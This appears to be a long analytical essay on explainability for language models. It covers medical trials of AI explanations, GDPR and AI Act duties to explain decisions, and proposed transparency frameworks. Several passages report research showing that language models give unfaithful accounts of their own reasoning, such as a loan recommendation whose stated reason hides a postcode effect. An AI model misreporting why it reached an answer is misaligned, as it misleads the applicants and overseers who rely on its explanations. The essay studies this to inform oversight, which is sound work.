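If a bank already has an applicant's income, debts and payment history in a table, it has little reason to ask a language model for a credit score, and Rudin's rule would fully apply. In the diabetes experiment by Mannocci and colleagues, which used a table of clinical measurements, the language model was right 71% of the time and the conventional model 75%. The language model was old, and the conventional model isn't easy to interpret either, but the result doesn't support using a language model with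 this kind of data.

Suppose instead that the applicant sends a letter. A language model could extract her income and debts, an employee could check the figures against the letter, and a readable rule could determine the decision. The opaque step then produces figures that anyone can check. Leonelli proposes a more elaborate version, in which a readable probability model makes the inference. But this approach loses anything in the letter that the language model isn't asked to extract, such as the reason for a missed payment.

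For other tasks there is no readable substitute. A list of rules can't summarise forty pages of hospital notes or draft a reply to a complaint. Rudin's rule would permit a language model here, since no readable model performs as well. But her criticism of explanations still applies, and the experiments with planted hints suggest that it extends to language models' explanations of their own answers. A hospital that wants the summary therefore has to decide whether good test results are enough without a reliable explanation.

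### Medicine without mechanisms

In a 2019 essay, the philosopher Alex John London argued against any general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium steadies mood. London thinks they were right to prescribe both, because experience and trials had shown the benefits.

London adds that treatments based on convincing explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer because theory predicted that this would prevent the disease from returning. Trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene to prevent it got more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who didn't take it. A doctor's judgement can also be as opaque to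 her colleagues as a neural network. If a hospital chooses the less accurate of two systems because its staff can understand how that system works, he argues, some patients' diagnoses will be missed.

Critics of black boxes often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the network to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the care hospitals normally provided, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision without testing it for that purpose.

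He's right about where the mistake lies. But a trial that sent patients home would have revealed the problem only after some asthma patients had left, while a doctor who could read the model might have seen it on the first day.

### How far does the comparison with drugs go?

Language models change much faster than drugs. A drug trial tests one molecule at a stated dose for a stated condition, and a patient five years later takes the same pill. Wood and Rebera note that when developers retrain a system every few months or weeks, newer versions may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI had moved on to newer models by the time the results came out.

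A chatbot's uses are also much less fixed. It will answer almost any question, however it is worded, and a trial of its discharge summaries is weak evidence about its advice on drug doses. Researchers also don't know in advance which details of a prompt will matter. In the experiment with emergency cases, changing only the patient's social profile changed the advice.

Frequent model updates are a bigger problem when serious errors are rare. If a hospital checks *n* randomly chosen cases and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. After 300 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be about one in a hundred, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such cases. Strictly, the hospital has to start the count again for each new version of the model.

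The comparison with drugs still has some use. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for conditions that no trial covered, so drugs aren't always used as strictly as the comparison suggests. A hospital can also make its language model more like a drug by running a fixed version, limiting it to one task, and testing it again before any update. London similarly calls for approval for specific tasks, trials that compare the model with usual care, and continued checks after deployment. His argument supports using an opaque model under those conditions, but not putting a general chatbot on every ward computer. Chen and colleagues' review of clinical studies found that few language models have been through anything like a drug trial.

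### False reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) go further than London. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors judge individual cases. They describe an "interpretability gap": the software presents an explanation, and a person then has to decide what it means (summarised in HealthITAnalytics, *Navigating the black box AI debate in healthcare*). People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves.

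A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced the output most, but it doesn't show what the model detected there. If the colour falls on the lower part of a lung, a doctor may assume the model found fluid, when it may have reacted to something else in the same place. Rudin gives an example in which the heat map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one for why it might show a flute.

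Ghassemi and colleagues also warn that an explanation adds another source of error. If a model is right 90% of the time, and its explanations are faithful 90% of the time regardless of whether the model is right, a doctor gets a correct answer with a faithful explanation only 81% of the time. They would rather hospitals validate models thoroughly than rely on explanations. They agree with much of Rudin's analysis of the problem, but she would replace black-box models instead.

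Their argument is about reassurance in a single case. It is weaker when applied to developers who look for patterns across thousands of explanations. They also wrote before ChatGPT. A language model's explanation is written in sentences, so the doctor no longer has to guess what a patch of colour means, but she still has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

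People often accept wrong advice from computers even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. An explanation that prevented even half of those errors would be very valuable.

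One of the larger clinical experiments suggests that explanations do little to protect clinicians from a biased model's errors. A team led by Sarah Jabbour asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from written cases, and randomly assigned them to see an AI model's predictions with or without explanations (The Hospitalist gives the design). Some of the models were deliberately biased. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased models lowered accuracy by just over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. Clinicians mostly didn't use the explanations, even though these openly showed that a model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

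Other clinical results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight papers, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Hatherley and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate and more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

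Language models can explain themselves in far more detail, and this seems at first to help a lot in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The plausible range for the second difference is 0.3 to 14.2 points.

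Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists notice its errors, but their figures don't show this clearly. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't, so part of the radiologists' gain probably came from better advice. The benefit remained in one analysis that adjusted for this, but it was not significant in another that included only cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong. That second analysis left out the cases where help could have mattered most. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about equally often whether or not they saw the reasoning. They did worst when given a list of five possible diagnoses, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

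The clearest positive result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that 60% of the answers were right. People who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected many more of its mistakes than people who saw only the answers. They also accepted more of its correct answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%).

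The same researchers tried visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. On these puzzles, explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no advantage over the answer alone. In a small study with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose science and mathematics problems that their 125 participants mostly couldn't solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Explanations that argued for the answer made people accept more of the right answers (74.0%, up from 60.4%) and slightly more of the wrong ones. Only explanations that argued both for and against the answer made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, both by a clear margin.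 But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for the differences in the last row below.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Answer alone | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour's team, hospital clinicians | Change in accuracy with a biased model | −11 points | −9 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | Wrong diagnoses followed | 30.6% | 30.4% |
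| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | AI mistakes corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Palod and colleagues, science problems | Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 58.0% (for), 46.9% (for and against) |

A likely reason for the pattern is that an explanation helps when readers can check its steps. A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, but a radiologist who doesn't recognise a rare disease can't check much of an explanation about it. Consistent with this, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit and adding a chain of thought didn't restore it.

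Users' ratings are a poor test of whether an explanation helped them. Palod and colleagues had one model answer problems and a different model write one-sided explanations. Participants rated these explanations as more helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer (83.0%) than the reasoning the first model had written (56.5%). A hospital would learn more by including some wrong answers in a trial run and counting how many its doctors catch.

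### Reasons as something people are owed

Some people also think institutions owe reasons to the people they affect, however accurate the decisions are. Suppose a benefits office uses an opaque system that wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 eligible claimants. The office can truthfully tell each of those 100 that its system is right about 99% of eligible claimants. That doesn't help a woman who was refused because her record contains the income of someone with the same name. She can't point out the error if she doesn't know that income decided her claim.

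Leonelli calls a decision contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning and challenge a specific point in it. He argues that someone who disputes a set of LIME scores is disputing a different program from the one that refused her. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) make the related argument that current concepts of explainability in medicine can't accommodate patients' interests.

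One objection is that human officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who says he is turning down a proposal for lack of money when he is really worried that it would affect his own job. Lack of money may be a good justification, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't guide anyone, because he would still say no if someone found the money.

The manager's case suggests that a claimant needs a reason that binds the office, so that the office must reverse its refusal if the reason turns out to be false. An office can give such a reason without understanding its model. It can publish an income limit, apply it to everyone, and reverse a refusal when a claimant shows that her income is below the limit. The office may use a language model to read the payslips, but it decides the claim by the limit. If the office instead lets the model weigh everything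 together and then write a letter explaining the refusal, the claimant can disprove every sentence of the letter and still not know whether that should change the result.

Requiring a system to give reasons can make it less accurate. Suppose an explainable system wrongly refuses 300 eligible people, while an opaque one wrongly refuses 100, hardly any of whom can appeal successfully. If appeals correct more than 200 of the explainable system's wrongful refusals, it leaves fewer people wrongly refused than the opaque one. If few people appeal, the opaque system does less harm overall, and requiring reasons becomes harder to defend.

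The claim is also stronger for some decisions than for others. A patient having a scan read mostly wants the right diagnosis, and she could reasonably prefer a more accurate system that nobody can explain. Before surgery she needs to know the risks, the alternatives and how often such diagnoses are wrong, all of which her doctor can tell her without knowing how the model reached its diagnosis.

### What needs reasons and what needs testing

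A rule that every high-stakes model must be explainable treats the black box as one problem with one solution, which Hatherley and colleagues warn against. For safety, tested reliability matters most, provided the tests cover the model version and task in use. Explanations haven't protected people from wrong advice consistently enough to replace testing. A way to check the output can help more than an explanation. Wood and Rebera describe a security system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who looks at the video can see that the man has no weapon without knowing why the system made the mistake.

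Finding a model's faults does require reasons for its outputs, though they can be incomplete. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular kind of machine. Its accuracy could have dropped at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin is a strong critic of explanations, but she says that even an ordinary one would have exposed the problem. It's reasonable to give developers explanation tools that aren't good enough for doctors, because a false explanation wastes a developer's time but may lead a doctor to harm a patient.

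People who want to contest a decision need reasons that bind the institution, and an accuracy figure can't replace those reasons. For bail, benefits and credit, where readable models often perform as well as black boxes, Rudin's rule of using readable models instead is a good way to provide them. If an institution can't state a reason it would stand by, it shouldn't let a language model make the decision, even if the model does well in tests.

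Responsibility depends mainly on people's reasons for acting as they did. When a patient is harmed, an investigator needs to know who chose the model, what they had tested it for, who could have stopped it and what they knew at the time. Knowing why the model failed may help settle a dispute between the hospital and the developer, but it won't show whether the hospital should have been using the model. Wood and Rebera think people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and know enough about what the system does. They also think judgement can be exhausted, and they warn that involving a person doesn't guarantee that the person can intervene. A tired doctor who must handle hundreds of alerts a day, for example, has no real chance to prevent harm, even if the hospital holds her answerable for it.

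## What must be explained by law?

The main rules in the EU, the United States and Canada require organisations to explain certain things to certain people, but they don't forbid a bank to use a model just because nobody can explain its computation. A lender may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, a software company may have to tell the lender how well its system works, and a developer may have to describe its model to regulators or the public. Meeting one of these duties doesn't meet the others, since even a complete record of a developer's tests doesn't show why a lender refused a particular loan.

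### Explaining a decision to the person affected

The oldest of these rules in the EU is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are made by a machine alone. Where an exception applies, they can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, introductory text that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

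The EU's Court of Justice settled much of that argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold the rest. According to the judgment, the Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was untrue. The information showed that CK had very good credit, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

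The Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The company might instead say how much different data would have changed the result. If it claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

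An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges of data that are given the same value. With these, she could have recalculated an ordinary credit score. A language model's formula is a file of billions of weights, from which she would learn nothing. The Court's procedure for trade secrets wouldn't make those weights any easier to understand.

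The GDPR rule also has a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank may escape it by having an employee make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court narrowed this gap by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It is less clear how far that reasoning extends to a language model's summary or recommendation.

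Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the decision. Someone who believes that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Under the article's last paragraph, which is on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right exists only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have little practical effect alongside the GDPR.

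For consumer loans, the more important rule may be in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that Article 18(8) of the directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. This test is much easier to meet than one that requires a decision to be based solely on automated processing. Member states had to apply the directive through national laws from 20 November 2026. The directive protects only people who borrow for private purposes, so Article 86 could still matter to a sole trader who borrows for her business.

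American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed, and the duty is the same whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her she can request them. It can't just say she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, though the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her.

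### Explaining a system to the organisation that uses it

A bank can't explain a decision well if it knows little about the software behind it. Article 13 of the AI Act deals with this by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the "opacity and complexity" of some AI systems as a reason for this requirement.

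The supplier must also provide instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate or cause harm, and the measures that let people oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups. For example, a bank could learn from the instructions that a summariser tends to omit letters from long files, and tell its staff to check for them.

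Whether a language model can meet Article 13 depends on what "interpret" means. If it meant understanding the internal computation, no current language model would qualify, but the list of instructions suggests a less demanding reading. Suppliers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that a system with no such ability can still be lawful. Most of the list concerns tests, limits and oversight, which a supplier can document for an opaque model.

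### Which of the AI Act's duties apply in December 2026?

Article 13 doesn't apply yet. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and older guides still give that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them a week beforehand. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which the National Law Review notes include credit assessment. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

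It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus didn't give it a new date, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without their own start date still apply from 2 August 2026. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the part of the Act containing the rules that define them.

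The amended Article 111 creates a bigger obstacle. The Act will apply to the suppliers and users of a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date only if someone significantly changes its design after that date. For Annex III systems the start date is in December 2027, so this limit covers every such system in use today. On a plain reading, a person refused a loan today can't yet rely on Article 86, even though it is formally in force. A court might disagree, since lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86 itself.

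The same provision could keep some systems outside the Act for years. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of a hiring system that reaches the market before December 2027 and never changes significantly (Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). The exemption may be less useful for products built on language models, because developers often replace the models. A new model could count as a significant change to the design, though the Omnibus doesn't say so. A supplier might keep an older, less accurate model rather than risk losing the exemption.

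Systems meant for public authorities must comply in any case, and the Omnibus sets their deadline at 2 August 2030. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives 31 December 2030, but the regulation is the binding text.

Some transparency rules did start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists those in Article 50, which, for instance, require companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. That notice doesn't explain a decision, and the requirement wouldn't help an applicant whose bank used a language model internally, because she never talked to it.

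### Describing a model to regulators and the public

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to share information about them. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows that the amount depends on who receives it. Regulators can request technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model. Companies that build the model into their own products must receive enough information to have "a good understanding" of what it can and can't do. The public gets a summary of the content used to train the model. Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law.

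Developers don't have to prepare the documents for regulators and other companies if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, design and usage information. They must still provide the public summary and the copyright policy. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risks. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the gaps in what developers disclose may take a while to close. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026.

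State laws in the US have a narrower purpose. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires anyone to give a loan applicant reasons for a refusal, and a developer could comply with both while its customers used its model to refuse loans unfairly.

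Canada's federal financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, regulates the banks and insurers that use models, not the developers. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, will require institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, review models before using them and monitor them afterwards. The guideline covers AI and models bought from other companies. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) describes the task as proving to regulators how AI makes decisions. No bank could do that completely for a language model, but it could show what it uses the model for, how it tested the model and who can switch it off.

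| Rule | What someone must explain | To whom | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | How an automated decision used personal data | The person affected | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | The borrower | Applies through national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Formally applies, probably with no practical effect yet |
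| AI Act, Article 13 | A high-risk system's purpose, accuracy and limits | The organisation using it | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | A model's training, tests and limits | Regulators and companies that build on it; the public gets a summary of training content | Applies, but older models have until August 2027 |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusing credit | The applicant | Applies |
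| California SB 53 | Plans and tests for catastrophic risks | The public and the state | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | How an institution manages the risks of its models | The regulator | Starts in May 2027 |

### One refused loan

In the earlier example, a bank refused an applicant a personal loan over a missed payment that was the bank's own mistake. Her file might be sixty pages long, and the loan officer might read only a language model's one-page summary, which lists the missed March payment but leaves out the letter in which the bank admitted its mistake.

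In the United States, the bank must tell her the principal reason the officer refused, which is the missed payment. Regulation B doesn't require the bank to mention the language model or explain why the summary omitted the letter. The notice would state the reason truthfully and would probably comply with the rule, even though it gives a false picture of her record.

Still, the notice is faithful to the decision, so she can use it to ask the bank to reconsider. She knows the bank caused the missed payment and can send a copy of the letter.

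In the EU, she should be able to find out more under the Consumer Credit Directive, because the assessment involved automated processing of her personal data. The bank could argue that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions doesn't apply, because the officer made the decision. An honest explanation under the directive might read: "A language model summarised your file. Our officer read the summary but not the file, and refused your application because the summary listed a missed payment in March. Such summaries sometimes leave out relevant documents." The last sentence covers the risks of the processing, which the directive requires the bank to explain as well as its logic.

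The GDPR also gives her a general right to a copy of her personal data, whoever made the decision. A summary of her finances is almost certainly personal data, so if the bank kept it, she could ask for it and compare it with her own records. She would probably notice the missing letter within minutes. She wouldn't learn why the model left it out, but she wouldn't need the reason to get the decision corrected.

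### Would an unfaithful explanation be enough?

Now suppose the model also recommends "decline", the officer simply follows the recommendation, and the bank's letter copies the model's stated reason, that her debts are high for her income. As in the earlier example, the model would have recommended approval if she had lived in a different postcode.

The letter would break the US rule if her postcode was a principal reason, because the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, such as clerical mistakes, when the lender has procedures to prevent them. A lender that copied a model's account of itself without testing it would have trouble using that excuse, because many experiments have shown such accounts to be unreliable.

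If the GDPR rule applies, the letter would also fall short of the EU Court's standard because it doesn't describe the principles "actually applied". CK had much the same problem with Dun & Bradstreet, whose information contradicted its own profiling. The Court's test, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes it, also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. A language model can reliably produce an explanation that is easy to understand, but not one that is faithful.

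Enforcement is harder because the applicant can't see that the letter is wrong, and the bank may not know either. The Vienna court noticed the contradiction in CK's case because CK had been refused despite a good score. A refusal attributed to high debts looks plausible, so a regulator would have to test the model to find the problem.

The bank could run those tests itself before sending the letter, by changing the postcode, debts and income one at a time. The Court suggested something similar when it said that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. A letter based on these tests would be much better than one based on the model's own explanation.

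Randomness complicates these tests. In the earlier example of a one-word recommendation, the model had a 26% chance of writing "approve". If the bank ran the same application four times, the chance of at least one approval would be:

$$1-(1-0.26)^4\approx 0.70$$

So about 70% of the time, the model would recommend approval in at least one of four identical runs, and the bank would have to mention this randomness in its letter to be completely honest. The bank can avoid the randomness by always taking the model's most likely answer, but then a tiny change in wording might change the decision in a close case. It would avoid both problems by deciding with a written lending rule and using the model only to extract figures.

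Górski worries that lenders can also give useless explanations by telling applicants too little, such as that a "black box" was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no link to their situation. He thinks the right to an explanation should include a legal justification for the decision as well as a technical account. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her age, 55, contributed 40% towards its refusal. She can't become younger, but she may be able to argue that the lender discriminated against her. A legal justification would require the lender to explain why it was entitled to count her age at all.

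Górski is right that applicants need the justification, but it should not replace the technical account, because a bank can justify a refusal by citing high debts even when debts had nothing to do with it. His proposal includes both.

### Does a human reviewer protect the applicant?

Many of these rules assume that having a person involved makes a decision safer. The GDPR goes furthest, since its rule on automated decisions can cease to apply if a person really makes the decision. Some financial regulators doubt that this protection works. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than having a person involved.

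The refused loan shows why they might be right. An officer with forty applications to decide in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, which is too little time to read sixty pages and decide carefully. The officer is likely to trust the summary, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment trusted wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The bank can then say that a person decided, and the applicant may lose rights that she would have had if the model had decided alone, unless another rule, such as the Consumer Credit Directive, gives her similar protection.

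If the bank itself is accountable for every wrongful refusal, its managers have a reason to find out how often the summaries omit something important and, if they do, to give officers more time. Managers have less reason to check if they can point to an officer's signature. But accountability works only if somebody discovers the wrongful refusals. The applicant is often best placed to do that, so she still needs specific and accurate reasons.

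A person who reviews a refusal after a complaint can find mistakes much more easily than the officer who approved it without scrutiny, because the applicant has said what is wrong and sent the letter that the summary left out. The review can protect the applicant even if nobody understands the model, provided that the reviewer reads the original file and has the authority to reverse the decision.

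## Is there a framework that joins model, interface and governance?

Someone reviewing a complaint needs to know which version of the model the institution used, what the employee saw on the screen, and who decided the software was fit for the job. The model's developer, a software company and the institution may each hold part of this information. Many papers conclude that there is no unified framework for transparency, and several then propose one, but they don't all mean the same thing by "unified framework".

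### What do authors say is missing?

Palikhe and colleagues use "framework" to mean a classification. In the September version of their review, they call a unified framework "essential" for examining explanation methods across model architectures, and they supply one by sorting the methods by Transformer design. This can help a researcher choose a method, but it doesn't cover what a hospital should record or who should answer a complaint.

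In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) use "framework" to mean a set of audit tools. They point out that medical experts and compliance officers are supposed to oversee AI systems, yet the main evaluation libraries require programming. Some hosted products are easier to use but send the data to an outside server, which creates legal problems if the data includes patient records. They found no single tool that non-programmers could use, that kept sensitive data in-house and that supported continuous monitoring.

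In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe a chain of accountability for establishing who must answer when a model's output contributes to harm. They follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A company that publishes a long report nobody can act on is somewhat transparent but not accountable.

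If "framework" means a classification, researchers have published several, so the claim that one is missing is out of date. Audit software also exists, but it mostly checks a model's outputs, not why the model produced them. The claim is strongest for accountability, because evidence has to pass between organisations that may have little reason to share it.

### Fitting explanations to their readers

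In 2023, Vera Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research published *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, an early attempt to connect model, interface and governance. They discussed four approaches to transparency: reporting on models, publishing test results, explaining outputs and communicating uncertainty. For each, they asked who needed the information and what for. The paper was a research roadmap with questions for others to answer, so it didn't give institutions a procedure to follow.

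Francisco Herrera and Reyes Calderón proposed LoBOX, a framework for managing the opacity that nobody can remove, in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*. Under LoBOX, an institution would set limits on that opacity and give responsibility for oversight to people who can justify their decisions. In Herrera's related review, the explanation also depends on the reader's expertise, the stakes, and whether the reader needs to understand a decision or contest it.

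This is a sensible way to think about a language model, but the institution still has a hard decision to make. A hospital that can't explain a model's advice must decide whether the remaining opacity is acceptable for drafting letters, suggesting drug doses, or neither.

TAXAL, from September 2025, gives more detailed instructions. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues say a designer should identify the reader, decide what she needs from an explanation, choose a method, weigh the trade-offs, and test the result where people will use it. They distinguish between the need for an explanation she can understand (cognitive), one that helps her do her job (functional), and one that reflects what produced the output (causal). A patient might get a reason in plain language, while her doctor also learns how different facts would have changed the diagnosis.

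TAXAL is useful because an explanation can meet one of these needs but not another. But it relies on existing methods for the causal part, such as changing the input or tracing the computation, and these can't guarantee a complete account. A hospital could use TAXAL to write a good list of requirements and still find that it includes one no supplier can meet.

### Measuring outputs and explanations

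LLM-FACETS, from May 2026, is open-source software with a browser interface. An engineer can see which claims in an answer lack support, a pharmacologist can check answers about drug interactions against trusted documents, and a compliance officer can export the scores and settings for an audit. It recommends using at least two measures of the same property and flags them if their correlation is below 0.5.

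One of its measures is the model's average confidence in its own wording:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. Suppose the model writes a ten-token answer about a drug, giving nine tokens a probability of 99% and the tenth, the dose, only 40%. The average is about 90% per token, which looks reassuring despite the low probability for the dose. LLM-FACETS also displays each token separately, so a careful auditor could spot this. However, a low probability may only mean that the probability was split between equivalent phrasings, such as "twice daily" and "two times a day".

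The software also has a "Faithfulness" score, which measures how many of an answer's claims the retrieved documents support. It doesn't measure whether the answer accurately reports what caused it, so an answer that leaves out its real cause can still get a perfect score.

Lucas and colleagues checked 18 of their measures against standard software. That is good evidence that the program calculates the scores correctly, but not that it helps a compliance officer catch more dangerous answers.

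Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, is more interested in how explanations change after a system goes into use. TRACE is a set of seven instruments, and the main one is an "Explainability Debt Score":

$$\text{EDS}=\frac{\text{sampled decisions without an adequate explanation}}{\text{all sampled decisions}}$$

TRACE scores the adequacy of an explanation as a weighted sum of three numbers. Half the weight goes to how much of the prediction the top SHAP features account for, 30% to how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the features, and 20% to how stable explanations of similar decisions are from week to week. An explanation that scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 gets a total of 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.78, which is above the general threshold of 0.75. An explanation can therefore pass when the two methods disagree quite a lot about which features mattered, and even when they agree, they could both be wrong.

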